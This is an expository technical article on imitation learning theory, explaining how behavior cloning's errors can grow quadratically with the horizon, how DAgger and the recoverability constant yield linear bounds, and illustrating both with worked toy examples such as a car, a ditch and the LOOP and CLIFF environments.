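# Recoverability and environment structure in imitation learning: when errors grow linearly and when quadratically with the horizon

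## Cloned policies, mistakes and the horizon

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by copying someone or something that can already do it. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) call whatever supplies the examples the "expert", whether or not it is human. Developers have long used the method in robotics and self-driving cars, and they now also use it to train agents built on language models, such as programs that click through web pages. They record a teacher model doing the task and train another model on the recordings. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) treats this as a plain case of imitation.

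A program that copies an expert almost perfectly still makes occasional mistakes. Some do only brief harm, while others spoil the rest of the task. The usual way to distinguish these cases is to lengthen the task and measure how the loss grows. When the number of steps doubles, the loss may double or quadruple.

### States, policies and value

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process. At each step the process is in some state, the agent picks an action and collects a reward, and the process moves to a new state. The probabilities of that move depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. A policy assigns each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, called the horizon H. Each reward is between 0 and 1, so the total reward for an episode is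 at most H.

The value Vₜ(s) of a policy is the total reward it can expect from step t to the end, starting in state s. The action value Qₜ(s, a) is the same total when the agent first takes action a, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows the policy afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage:

Aₜ(s, a) = Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s).

The size of a negative advantage is the expected return lost through a single deviation. All three quantities are defined for a particular policy, so the loss from the same wrong turn can depend on whether the expert or the learner drives afterwards.

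The learner sees only the expert's behavior, not the rewards, and the expert need not be optimal. The learner has to keep the imitation gap small. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) defines this gap as the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's.

A policy's state distribution at step t describes how often the policy is in each state at that step over many runs. Averaging these distributions over all H steps gives the distribution of states that the policy visits. Two policies that act differently generally visit different states, even in the same environment.

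### Cloning and DAgger

Behavior cloning treats imitation as supervised learning. The training data are pairs of a state and the action the expert took there, recorded over a number of episodes. A learning algorithm searches its policy class, the set of policies it can represent, for one that mismatches the expert's actions as rarely as possible (or minimizes a smoother loss). It does this without further input from the expert or interaction with the environment. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call this the dominant approach to learning from recordings alone.

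The weakness of the method already appeared in an early system on real roads. Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, trained ALVINN, a small neural network, to steer a converted Chevrolet van, using about five minutes of camera images and a person's steering. The person kept to the middle of the road, so the data held no examples of getting back from the edge. Pomerleau therefore shifted and rotated each image in software to create 14 extra views, as if the van stood up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off line. A simple formula supplied the steering that would correct the error in each view.

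Interactive imitation instead keeps the expert available during training. Its best-known form is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The first round is usually plain cloning. In each later round, the current policy runs in the environment, and the expert labels the states it reaches with the actions the expert would have taken there. The algorithm adds these pairs to the earlier data and trains a new policy on all of it. At the end, it keeps the policy that performs best in validation. In the early rounds, the expert can also choose the actions for some of the steps, because a poor policy reaches states that a better one would never see.

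Ross and colleagues compared the two methods on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. Training on more laps of expert driving did not improve the clone. The laps were much alike and contained hardly any recoveries, so the kart kept falling off. After 15 rounds of DAgger, at one lap a round, the kart no longer fell off.

The reason is that the training error is averaged over the states the expert visits. Let ε be the disagreement rate, the probability per step that the learner's action differs from the expert's. Cloning makes ε small on the expert's states, and a test on held-out demonstrations measures it on those same states. When the learner runs, its own actions determine which states it visits. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car approaching a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who was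 braking a moment ago is nearly always still braking, so a policy that repeats its last action scores very well. On the road, one mistaken touch of the brake becomes the input for the next decision, and the car keeps braking, which the tiny ε on the expert's states did not predict even though it was accurate for those states.

Computer-use agents have the same problem. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) reports that cloned agents get no effective training signal in the states they reach themselves. Its remedy is to collect successful continuations from those states. The success rates of three base models rose from a little over 30% to more than 50% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Because the comparison is with the base models, the gain reflects both the new states and additional training in general.

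### Counting the cost of a mistake

How much can a small ε on the expert's states cost? Take an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, and a learner whose disagreement rate on the expert's states is ε at every step. Until its first disagreement, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done. It is therefore still among the expert's states, and the probability that the first disagreement falls on step t is at most ε. After that, only the end of the episode limits the damage. The learner can lose the reward of step t and of the H − t steps that follow. Adding up over all steps gives

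ε·H + ε·(H − 1) + … + ε·1 = εH(H + 1)/2,

or about εH²/2.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the bound as εH², which is twice as large. The factor of two depends on when the disagreements occur. If ε is only an average over the episode, all of the disagreement could fall on the first step, where the learner would err with probability εH and lose up to H each time. *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (Syed and Schapire) reaches the same bound by counting whole episodes. At most a fraction εH of them contain a disagreement, and the learner can lose at most H in each.

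The loss grows only linearly with the horizon H if each mistake loses at most a fixed amount of reward c, however long the episode. A learner that errs with probability ε per step makes εH mistakes on average, so its expected loss is at most cεH. But here ε must be the error rate on the states the learner itself visits, because after recovering from a mistake it continues from wherever it has ended up. DAgger aims to reduce this rate. Ross and colleagues prove a bound of this form in which c is the recoverability constant μ, the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert acts from then on.

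Both sums take ε as given, however the learner came to have that error rate. Ross and Bagnell had shown their bound to be tight with a small example in which a policy with error rate ε loses on the order of εH². In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out that how the policy is learned matters, because behavior cloning loses nothing on this same example once it has seen a single demonstration.

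### A car on a road

A toy example illustrates both kinds of growth. A car drives for H steps and earns 1 for every step it completes on the road. The expert never leaves the road. The clone leaves it with probability ε on each step it begins there, and earns nothing while it is off the road. In version A the car returns after one step, and in version B it returns after k steps. In version C the car falls into a ditch beside the road and never gets out.

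Version A loses εH exactly, because every step starts on the road and carries the same risk. Version B loses about kεH. The true figure is slightly lower, since the end of the episode cuts some excursions short and a car that is already off the road cannot leave it again. In version C the car earns the reward of step t only if it has made no mistake in the first t steps, which has probability (1 − ε)ᵗ. Summing these probabilities and subtracting from H gives a loss of

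H − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ)/ε.

Rajaraman and colleagues write the same quantity as a sum over the time of the first error, and note that it can exceed neither H nor εH². With ε = 0.001, and k = 10 in version B, the expected losses are:

| | H = 100 | H = 200 | H = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A (back after one step) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Version B (back after ten steps) | 0.95 | 1.94 | 19.8 |
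| Version C (never back) | 4.9 | 18.8 | 1,136 |
| The estimate εH²/2 | 5 | 20 | 2,000 |

Between 100 and 200 steps, the loss in version A doubles and the loss in version C nearly quadruples. The estimate εH²/2 is close in both columns. At 2,000 steps, it implies that the car loses all the reward, but the actual loss is only 1,136. By then the car has an 86% chance of being in the ditch, where a second mistake can't add to the loss. The loss grows quadratically only while εH, roughly the chance of at least one mistake, is small.

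Beyond that point the curve straightens. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 steps multiplies the loss in version C by about 2.7, and for very long episodes the loss is H minus about 1,000, the number of steps the car manages before its first mistake. So a straight line on a plot of loss against horizon is not enough to show that a policy does well. Version A and version C at long horizons both produce one, but the slopes differ, because each extra step loses a thousandth of a point in version A and nearly a whole point in version C.

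The saturation seen with ditches also occurs in sequence prediction. Ross and colleagues quote a formula by Kääriäinen for a program that predicts a sequence, using each prediction as input to the next. The formula matches a case in which every slip flips a two-valued output and only another slip flips it back. With ε = 0.001, the expected number of wrong outputs is about 4.7 in 100 steps, 17.7 in 200 and 755 in 2,000. The error rate levels off at one wrong output for every two steps.

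Version B shows that whether a mistake is effectively permanent depends on the horizon. If the car needs 500 steps to get back, an episode of 100 or 200 steps ends before it can recover, and the losses are exactly those of version C. An experimenter who ran only short episodes would see quadratic growth and might well conclude, wrongly, that the car could never recover.

The two meanings of ε can give very different values in this example. In all three versions, the clone's disagreement rate with the expert is 0.001 on the expert's states. If the clone in version C also steers wrongly whenever it is off the road, its disagreement rate on its own states over 2,000 steps is about 0.57.

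Real tasks fall all along this range. Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning did excellently on the benchmarks then used to study imitation, and concluded that those benchmarks were too easy to show compounding errors. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examined why some robots do better when they carry out several actions before looking again. Compounding errors were one possible explanation. They played a large part when the robot had only 100 demonstrations to learn from, but otherwise measures to counter them changed the best number of actions between looks only modestly.

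Versions A, B and C have the same ε on the expert's states, so something else must separate them. Recovery can come from the environment or from the learner. In Super Tux Kart, the game puts a fallen kart back in the center of the track. ALVINN could steer itself back to the middle because Pomerleau had trained it on shifted views. Ross and colleagues also cloned a player of Super Mario Bros., and their clone often stood pressed against an obstacle until time ran out. It needed to jump, but the expert always jumped from farther away, so the recordings did not show a jump from that position. The expert could have jumped from there and lost only a little time.

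Swamy and colleagues use two small environments that differ in this way. In CLIFF, one mistake leads to a state that nobody can leave. In LOOP, it leads to a state that is absent from the demonstrations. A way back exists, but the learner may keep making errors for the rest of the horizon. Version C could be either one. For the loss to grow only in proportion to H, is it enough that the environment has a way back, or that the expert would take it, or must the learner also be able to take it?

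## The recoverability constant

The recoverability constant μ measures how much a mistake costs when the expert is the one who has to get back. Start in any state s at any step t and take any action a. Let the expert act until the episode ends, and compare the expected reward with what the expert would have earned from s without the interference. The largest shortfall is μ:

μ = max over s, a and t of [Qₜ(s, πᴱ(s)) − Qₜ(s, a)]₊

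Here Q is the expert's action value and πᴱ(s) is the action the expert takes in s. The plus sign sets negative differences to zero, so an action that beats the expert's does not increase μ. Foster and colleagues use this form. For an expert with one fixed action in each state, Qₜ(s, πᴱ(s)) equals Vₜ(s), and μ is the size of the expert's most negative advantage.

The constant μ differs across the three versions of the road. In version A, a wrong turn loses one reward, so μ = 1. In version B, a wrong turn loses k rewards, or fewer if the episode ends first, so μ = k in any episode of at least k steps. In version C, a wrong turn on step t loses all H − t + 1 remaining rewards. This loss is largest on the first step, so μ = H. Steering has no effect while the car is off the road, so off-road states do not change μ in any version.

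### From one mistake to a whole episode

The performance difference lemma turns a limit on the cost of one mistake into a limit on the loss over an episode. Let J be a policy's expected total reward and π(s) the learner's action in state s. Then

J(expert) − J(learner) = Σₜ E[Qₜ(s, πᴱ(s)) − Qₜ(s, π(s))],

where the average at each step t runs over the states the learner visits at that step. The states come from the learner, but the values Q still come from the expert.

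The lemma comes from *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002), which proves it for infinite episodes with discounted rewards. *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) goes through the proof line by line and leaves the fixed-horizon version as an exercise. Kakade and Langford were interested in improving a policy by trial and error. In that setting, the lemma implies that a policy may have almost no room for improvement on the states it visits and still be far from optimal, because the gap depends on the average room for improvement over the states an optimal policy visits.

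Ross and colleagues prove the fixed-horizon version by replacing the expert with the learner one step at a time. Let Jₜ be the expected reward when the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. J₀ is the expert's expected reward and J_H is the learner's.

1. The imitation gap is J₀ − J_H, which equals (J₀ − J₁) + (J₁ − J₂) + … + (J_{H−1} − J_H). This is only arithmetic and holds in any environment.
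2. Compare Jₜ₋₁ with Jₜ. In both cases the learner acts for the first t − 1 steps, so both arrive at step t with the learner's distribution of states. One then takes the expert's action and the other takes the learner's, and the expert acts from then on. The difference is therefore the average of Qₜ(s, πᴱ(s)) − Qₜ(s, π(s)) over the learner's states. This uses the Markov property: what the expert can still earn must depend only on the present state and action. If the learner's rough driving had worn down the tires and the state did not record it, Q would give the wrong value. Adding up these differences gives the lemma.
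3. Where the learner and the expert choose the same action, the difference is zero. This requires an expert with one definite action in each state. Where they choose differently, the difference is at most μ, by definition. Each term is therefore at most μ times the probability that the two disagree at step t.
4. Let ε be the learner's disagreement rate on its own states, averaged over the episode. The H probabilities of disagreement then add up to Hε, and the imitation gap is at most μHε.

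The mistakes need not be independent or equally likely at every step. Swamy and colleagues also write the lemma in the opposite direction, as an average over the expert's states, where cloning keeps ε small. That version uses the learner's action values, so μ does not bound them.

The toy road example shows how tight the bound is. Suppose again that the clone leaves the road with probability 0.001 on each step it starts there, that k = 10, and that the clone steers as the expert would when it is off the road.

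| | μ | Bound, H = 100 | Loss, H = 100 | Bound, H = 2,000 | Loss, H = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Version B | 10 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| Version C | H | 9.5 | 4.9 | 1,730 | 1,136 |

The bound is exact in version A and almost exact in version B. In version C it is about twice the true loss in short episodes, because it assigns every mistake the loss that a mistake on the first step would cause.

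The bound becomes much looser if the clone also steers wrongly in the ditch. The disagreement rate over 2,000 steps is then 0.57, so μHε is roughly 2.3 million, even though the total reward in an episode is at most 2,000. The lemma still gives 1,136, since nothing the car does in the ditch changes its reward. The bound is loose only because it assumes that every disagreement loses the full μ.

### How the definition changed

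Ross and colleagues' theorem assumes that no action raises the expert's expected future cost by more than some number u, in any state that the learner reaches with positive probability. They did not name this constant. With costs translated into rewards, u is a one-sided bound like μ, but over fewer states. In the worst case u grows in proportion to the horizon, and they note that training on the learner's own states then has no better guarantee than cloning.

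That worst case can occur even when the learner can ask the expert about any state. Swamy and colleagues construct a problem in which μ is as large as the horizon H and a classification error of κ leads to a gap of order κH². For the gap to grow only linearly with H in this problem, the learner's error rate would have to shrink in proportion to 1/H.

Ross and colleagues name two cases in which u stays small. In the first, the task's cost is the number of disagreements with the expert. Then u is at most 1, because an expert who takes over never disagrees with itself. In the second, within a few steps of a mistake, the expert returns to a distribution of states close to the one it would have been in without the mistake. With rewards between 0 and 1, any remaining difference between the two distributions can reduce expected reward by up to its own size on every later step. Suppose the expert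 gets out of a ditch within two steps 99% of the time and otherwise never does. The distributions then differ by only 0.01, but the difference persists, and in an episode of 10,000 steps one mistake loses about 100 in expected reward. So u stays bounded only if the sum of the differences over the rest of the episode is bounded. This holds if the expert's chain of states mixes at an exponential rate, a condition given in a footnote in their paper.

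Some later papers use the absolute value of the difference, so that a large gain counts as much as a large loss. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, define recoverability this way and remark that they could drop the extra requirement with a slightly worse result. The two definitions agree for an expert that is optimal in every state, because no action can then beat the expert's. For other experts they can differ greatly. For example, an expert driver might be on a slow road that gives a reward of 0.5 per step, next to a fast road that gives 1. The expert stays on whichever road it is already on, so it never switches from slow to fast. A learner that turns onto the fast road at the start gains 0.5 on nearly every remaining step, which makes the absolute-value constant about H/2 even though the learner loses nothing by departing from the expert.

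Foster and colleagues keep the one-sided constant for experts with a fixed action in each state and use the absolute value for experts that choose actions at random. Such an expert does better than its own average on some draws and worse on others, and the absolute-value constant limits how much this luck can vary over an episode. They leave open whether the one-sided constant would be enough.

Swamy and colleagues also change the definition of the constant, because the learner does not see the reward. They define recoverability for an expert together with a class of possible action-value functions, one for each reward the learner wants to be safe against. The constant is the largest difference, in absolute value, that a single action makes under any function in the class, so enlarging the class can never lower it.

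Swamy and colleagues also give a sufficient condition that does not involve rewards. A problem is m-recoverable if taking an arbitrary action and then m − 1 expert actions gives the same distribution of states as taking m expert actions. Only m rewards can then differ, each by at most 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the loss is at most m. (Swamy and colleagues let rewards run from −1 to 1, which makes the bound 2m.) Their LOOP environment has a constant of 1 for an expert that always heads back to the rewarding state. For CLIFF, no constant below the horizon is large enough, provided the expert never ends up at the bottom.

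The condition is stricter than it needs to be. In version B, the car meets it with m = k as long as "on the road" is a single state. If the state also records how far the car has driven, a car that spends k steps off the road stays behind for good, and the two distributions never match again. But the car still loses only k, because the reward doesn't depend on distance. If the learner also had to do well under a reward for keeping level with a convoy, one trip off the road could lose all the remaining reward, and the constant would be H.

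When a language model writes step by step, its state is the prompt plus everything written so far, so a wrong word stays in the state. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, train a model to imitate a teacher, which can be the same model with extra information such as error messages or a correct solution. Their recoverability constant for the teacher is the most value that any single action can lose if the teacher writes the rest. When the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, this is the largest drop in the teacher's chance of success. If a slip in the algebra lowers that chance from 0.9 to 0.85, the loss is 0.05, even though the slip stays in the text.

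### Where the number misleads

Because μ is an amount of reward, it depends on the units. Multiplying every reward by ten makes μ ten times larger, even though every action still leads where it did before. Version C with a reward of 1/H per step has μ = 1, as does version A with a reward of 1 per step. The bound is Hε in both, but that is a share Hε of the total reward the car could earn in version C and only a share ε in version A. Saying that "μ is constant" therefore means little unless the maximum reward per step is also given. Foster and colleagues instead cap the total reward of an episode at R, so μ lies between 0 and R, and μ/R is the share of R that one mistake can lose.

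The choice of convention also affects what a large μ can mean. If the reward per step is at most 1, a mistake that loses k must lower the reward on at least k steps. If a single step can have a much larger reward, a delivery robot that drops a parcel worth k and keeps going has the same μ as one that takes k steps without reward to return from a wrong corridor. The bound correctly treats them alike, because both lose k per mistake. But Swamy and colleagues describe μ as the number of steps the expert needs to recover, which fits only the second robot. This description can also fail when every reward is small. A car that pulls to one side for 100 steps and loses 0.01 on each has μ = 1, although it takes 100 steps to recover.

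A more practical problem is that μ is a maximum. Suppose version A also had a cliff in a far corner of the map, where neither the expert nor the clone ever goes. One wrong move there would lose nearly everything, so μ would jump to about H. For 2,000 steps, the bound would rise from 2 to about 4,000, while the loss would stay at 2. The definition of Ross and colleagues leaves out that corner because the learner never reaches it, but it still covers every action in the states the learner does reach. If the cliff runs along the left side of the road and the clone only ever errs to the right, their constant is H as well. A learner that picks actions at random, giving each at least a tiny probability, eventually reaches almost every state, so leaving out unreachable states hardly helps.

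Because the lemma only needs an average, Ross and Bagnell (2014) could base a training method, AggreVaTe, on it in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*. AggreVaTe runs the current policy up to a random step, tries an action, returns control to the expert and records the total cost until the end of the episode. Each run gives a sample of the expert's Q. The method then trains a policy to choose actions with a low recorded cost, instead of counting all disagreements with the expert equally. In the limit of long training, it guarantees a gap of at most H times the average cost of the remaining mistakes, a bound that does not depend on μ.

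Their motivating example is a learner that drives straight off a cliff. At the bottom, the expert and the learner would both go straight on, so they disagree only once in the episode. A method that counts disagreements could therefore select this policy. Since ε is 1/H and μ is about H, the bound μHε is about H and allows for the disaster, which a low ε alone would not have revealed.

Ross and Bagnell point out that averages of the expert's Q have a weakness of their own. They judge an action by what the expert would achieve after it, even when the learner can't do the same. In their example, two roads lead to a goal, a short one between cliffs and a long safe one. The expert drives the short road without trouble, but no policy the learner can represent can stay on it. The expert's Q always favors the short road, so the learner takes it and eventually falls.

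μ depends on both the environment and the expert. Suppose the ditch has a ramp that leads back to the road in k steps. Then μ = k if the expert uses the ramp, but μ = H if the expert stays in the ditch, even though the ramp is the same. A very bad expert can have μ = 0. If it drives into an inescapable ditch on its first step, every other action does at least as well, so any learner at least matches the expert's reward of zero.

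### How fast an interactive learner can improve

In a finite environment, how small ε can become in the bound μHε depends on the number of states S and the number of training episodes N. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, by Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, constructs an interactive learner whose expected disagreement rate on the states it visits is of order S/N. Multiplying by μH gives an expected imitation gap of order μSH/N.

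Their proof uses mirror descent, a method from online learning, but a simple counting argument gives the same rate. Suppose the learner stores the expert's action for each state it visits, separately for each step of the episode, and guesses wherever it has no stored action. It can then disagree with the expert only the first time it visits a state at a given step. With S states at each of H steps, it disagrees at most SH times during training. N episodes contain NH steps, so the disagreement rate is at most S/N. Because the learner fixes its policy before each episode, the fraction of steps on which it disagrees in that episode is an unbiased estimate of the policy's disagreement rate. If the learner picks one of the N policies at random for each run after training, its expected disagreement rate is therefore at most S/N.

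With 10 states, 100 steps and 10,000 training episodes, S/N is 0.001. The gap is then at most 0.1 if μ = 1 and at most 10 if μ = 100. In general, no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that if N is at least SH, then for every interactive learner there is an environment in which its expected gap is at least of order μSH/N.

The proof relies on μ scaling with the rewards. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues had earlier constructed environments in which even an interactive learner has a gap of order SH²/N. Multiplying every reward in these environments by μ/H limits an episode's total reward to μ, so no mistake can lose more than μ, and the gap shrinks by the same factor to μSH/N. The argument is valid, but most people would hardly call the resulting environments recoverable. A mistake can still lose a fixed share of the remaining reward,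 and μ is small only because the total reward is small.

Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions, rewards between 0 and 1 per step and μ = 1, in which every learner has an expected gap of at least order H/N for some reward function. Linear growth is therefore the best possible guarantee, even when the expert recovers at once. A small μ is enough for interactive learners to achieve it, but a learner with only recordings can still face a gap of order SH²/N when μ = 1.

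## Why the learner's own ability to recover matters

A clone can lose almost all the reward even in an environment where μ = 1. The bound μHε depends on how often the clone disagrees with the expert in the states the clone itself visits. Cloning does not control that rate, and the clone has to recover from its errors without the expert's help.

### The lemma on the expert's states

The performance difference lemma has a second form that fits this case. It averages over the states the expert visits, and it counts what the learner, not the expert, earns after each action. Write Qᴸ for the learner's action value. Then

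J(expert) − J(learner) = Σₜ E[Qᴸₜ(s, πᴱ(s)) − Qᴸₜ(s, π(s))],

where the average at each step t runs over the expert's states at that step, and over the learner's choice of action if it chooses at random.

The proof is the earlier one with the roles of expert and learner swapped. Let Kₜ be the expected reward when the expert acts for the first t steps and the learner acts for the rest. K_H is the expert's expected reward, K₀ is the learner's, and the imitation gap is the sum of the differences Kₜ − Kₜ₋₁. Kₜ and Kₜ₋₁ differ only in who acts at step t. In both cases, the expert acts before that step, so the state at step t follows the expert's distribution, and the learner acts afterwards.

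The learner-side recovery cost, λ, is the most that one wrong action can lose under these conditions:

λ = max over t, a and the states s the expert visits at step t of [Qᴸₜ(s, πᴱ(s)) − Qᴸₜ(s, a)]₊

A step adds at most λ to the sum if the learner and the expert disagree, and nothing if they agree. The imitation gap is therefore at most λHε, where ε is now the disagreement rate on the expert's states. Testing the learner on held-out demonstrations measures ε but gives no information about λ.

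With rewards between 0 and 1, λ is at most H, so the bound is again quadratic, εH². Swamy and colleagues derive a bound of this order for every method that compares the learner with the expert only on recorded states, including cloning. They show that it is tight using CLIFF, an example where recovery is impossible. This leaves open whether a cloned policy can do as badly where recovery is easy.

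λ depends on the learner as well as the environment. In the ditch with a k-step ramp, λ is about k if the learner takes the ramp and close to H if it does not, whatever the expert would do there. Finding λ therefore requires training the policy and watching what it does after a mistake.

### Three clones in LOOP

LOOP, an example Swamy and colleagues borrow from Ross and colleagues, shows how much the learner's own ability to recover matters. In a two-state version, the agent starts in s₁ and earns 1 for each step it begins there and 0 for each step it begins in s₂. Action a₁ keeps the agent in its current state, and a₂ moves it to the other state. The expert chooses a₁ in s₁ and would choose a₂ in s₂, so μ = 1.

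The expert never enters s₂, so every recorded pair has the same content: in s₁, choose a₁. The simplest rule that fits these recordings is to choose a₁ everywhere, which is wrong in s₂. Suppose three clones each choose a₂ by mistake on 0.1% of their steps in s₁, and differ only in s₂:

| What the clone does in s₂ | λ, H = 100 | Loss, H = 100 | λ, H = 2,000 | Loss, H = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
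| Goes back at once | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Picks an action at random | 2 | 0.20 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Stays | 94 | 4.8 | 865 | 1,135 |

All three clones have ε = 0.001 on the expert's states, so we cannot tell them apart with held-out demonstrations, however many we use. For the clone that stays, λHε is 9.4 in the short episode, about twice the true loss. In version C of the road, μHε was also about twice the true loss.

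*Model-based Offline Imitation Learning with Non-expert Data* (2022) defines a direct measure of a policy's ability to recover. The policy starts from a broad distribution of states and acts for k steps, and the measure is the distance between the resulting state distribution and the expert's. In LOOP, the clone that goes back does well with k = 1, and the clone that stays does badly at every k. Because the measure averages over starting states, a single state from which the policy never returns may hardly change it, even if λ is close to H.

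*Beyond Conservatism* (2026) tries to predict whether the agent can recover from a state before the agent visits it. Its method runs the policy forward in a learned model of the environment and scores how much the simulated steps resemble the expert's. In PointMaze, a navigation task, scores from longer simulated runs better predicted whether the policy got back to the expert's trajectory within 15 steps. The method uses the scores to direct exploration towards states the model has learned little about but from which the policy can probably return.

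### A recovery action that nobody demonstrates

A clone in LOOP may still generalize correctly by luck. In their paper on the value of interaction, Rajaraman and colleagues construct environments where luck is not enough, and where every method that learns only from recordings faces a gap of order SH²/N. The construction has S states, A actions and N recorded episodes:

1. One state, b, is bad. In every other state the expert's action earns 1 and sends the agent to a randomly drawn state, which is never b. Any other action earns nothing and leads to b.
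2. No action earns anything in b. The expert's action there sends the agent back to the random draw, and all the others leave it in b.
3. The expert's action is itself a random choice among the A actions, made separately for every state and every step. Knowing it in one place therefore reveals nothing about any other. (If the expert followed one rule at all steps, every episode would supply H examples of that rule, and a learner could escape the quadratic rate.)
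4. Of the S − 1 ordinary states, S − 2 are rare. Each comes up with probability 1/(N + 1) per draw.

The expert never enters b and earns H. If it took a wrong action, it would need one step to leave b. Rajaraman and colleagues state the result for any μ of at least 1, but with these rewards μ is 2, because the agent loses the reward for the wrong step and for the step in b. Halving all the rewards reduces μ to 1 and halves the gap, so the gap's order of growth stays the same.

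At any given step, a rare state is missing from all N recordings with probability about 1/e, or 37%. The learner therefore meets an unrecorded state with probability of order S/N per step, and of order SH/N over the first half of the episode, as long as SH/N is small. In an unrecorded state it can only guess, and with many actions it almost certainly guesses wrong and lands in b, where it must guess again at every step. If there are at least H actions, every guess fails until the episode ends with probability at least 1/4. The learner thus loses a reward of order H with probability of order SH/N, so its expected loss is of order SH²/N, which is quadratic in the horizon.

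An interactive learner also falls into b during training, but the expert then labels b, and the gap shrinks to order μSH/N. The factor of H is saved entirely because the expert can supply the missing action. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) discusses an earlier version of the construction with no way out of b. It notes that in an unrecorded state, the offline learner knows neither which action the expert would choose nor what any action would do. The learner could get the first from an expert and the second from a simulator.

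The condition of at least H actions is essential to this argument. The theorem does not cover smaller numbers of actions, but a calculation from the same construction suggests what happens there. A random guess in b is right with probability 1/A, so the learner escapes after A steps on average. If A is much smaller than H, each fall loses about A rewards however long the episode is, and the gap is of order ASH/N, which is linear in H. With 10 states and 10,000 recorded episodes, a learner that guesses at random would lose roughly:

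| | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 actions | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 actions | 1.4 | 100 |

Having few actions does not always protect the learner, though. In this construction the right action changes from step to step, so even a learner that keeps repeating one guess is eventually right. In LOOP the right action is always the same, so a clone that repeats the wrong one never leaves s₂. Random play also becomes much slower when recovery takes several correct moves in a row. If there are two actions, recovery takes ten correct moves in a row, and any wrong move sends the agent back to the first of them, the expert recovers in ten steps, while random play takes 2,046 on average.

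### What a simulator can replace

Spencer and colleagues compare cloning, DAgger and Forward Adversarial Imitation Learning (FAIL) in three environments that extend LOOP. FAIL comes from *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019). In all three environments, the agent earns 1 in s₁ and nothing elsewhere, and the expert chooses a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in all other states. The environments differ only in the length of the path back to s₁.

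FAIL learns from recordings of the expert's states and does not need the expert's actions. It trains a separate policy for each step, in order. For step t, it runs the policies it has already trained to see which states the learner reaches. It then searches for actions whose next states are as hard as possible to tell apart from the expert's states at step t + 1. This requires an environment or simulator in which to try actions, but no further help from the expert.

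| Way back to s₁ | Cloning | Next-state matching (FAIL) | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | εH² | εH | εH |
| k steps | εH² | εH² | kεH |
| None | εH² | εH² | εH² |

These are worst-case orders of growth, so a clone that happens to return from s₂ does much better than its entry. The error ε also measures something different in each column. For cloning it is disagreement on the expert's states, for DAgger it is disagreement on the learner's states, and for FAIL it is the remaining mismatch between next states.

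If the learner can return to the expert's states in one step, FAIL can find that step without a label, because the simulator shows that a₂ leads from s₂ to s₁, where the expert is. If returning takes k steps, no single action returns a distant learner to the expert's states, so comparing next states may not favor the right direction. Spencer and colleagues' guarantee for FAIL assumes that from any distribution of states, some policy can reduce the mismatch to ε in a single step, and they acknowledge that this is often a very strong requirement. DAgger does not need this assumption, because the expert labels every step of the way back.

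A simulator also makes it possible to compare whole episodes. Let ε be the largest average difference per step between the learner's episodes and the expert's under any reward function in a given class. Swamy and colleagues prove that the gap is at most 2Hε. This holds without any recoverability condition, even in CLIFF, because ε already includes the consequences of each mistake. If a learner falls off the cliff on its first step in one episode out of 1,000, it differs from the expert on every later step of that episode, and all of those steps count toward ε.

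The drawback is a harder search. In a tree-structured environment, the learner may have to choose among Aᴴ whole paths, whereas recorded or expert-labeled states at each level would leave it only about AH separate choices.

Even a perfect simulator does not remove the whole penalty in the worst case. In their paper on the limits of imitation, Rajaraman and colleagues give a method for learners who know all the transition probabilities. The learner copies the expert in recorded states and, in other states, chooses actions that bring its state distribution close to the expert's. The resulting gap is of order SH^(3/2)/N, a factor of √H smaller than cloning's, and the later paper reports that this dependence on H is optimal.

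### Coverage

The examples so far depend on states that the recordings leave out. If the expert visits every state the learner reaches, a low disagreement rate on the expert's states also limits the rate on the learner's. Let dᴸ(s) and dᴱ(s) be the probabilities that the learner and the expert are in state s at step t. The coverage ratio C is the largest value of dᴸ(s)/dᴱ(s) over all states and steps. Then the learner's probability of disagreeing at step t is

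Σₛ dᴸ(s)·P(disagree in s) = Σₛ dᴱ(s)·[dᴸ(s)/dᴱ(s)]·P(disagree in s) ≤ C·Σₛ dᴱ(s)·P(disagree in s).

The last sum is the disagreement rate on the expert's states at that step. Averaged over the episode, the learner's rate on its own states is therefore at most Cε. Putting this into the bound from the previous section gives a gap of at most CμHε. The general bound εH² holds as well, so Spencer and colleagues conclude that

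imitation gap ≤ min(CμHε, εH²).

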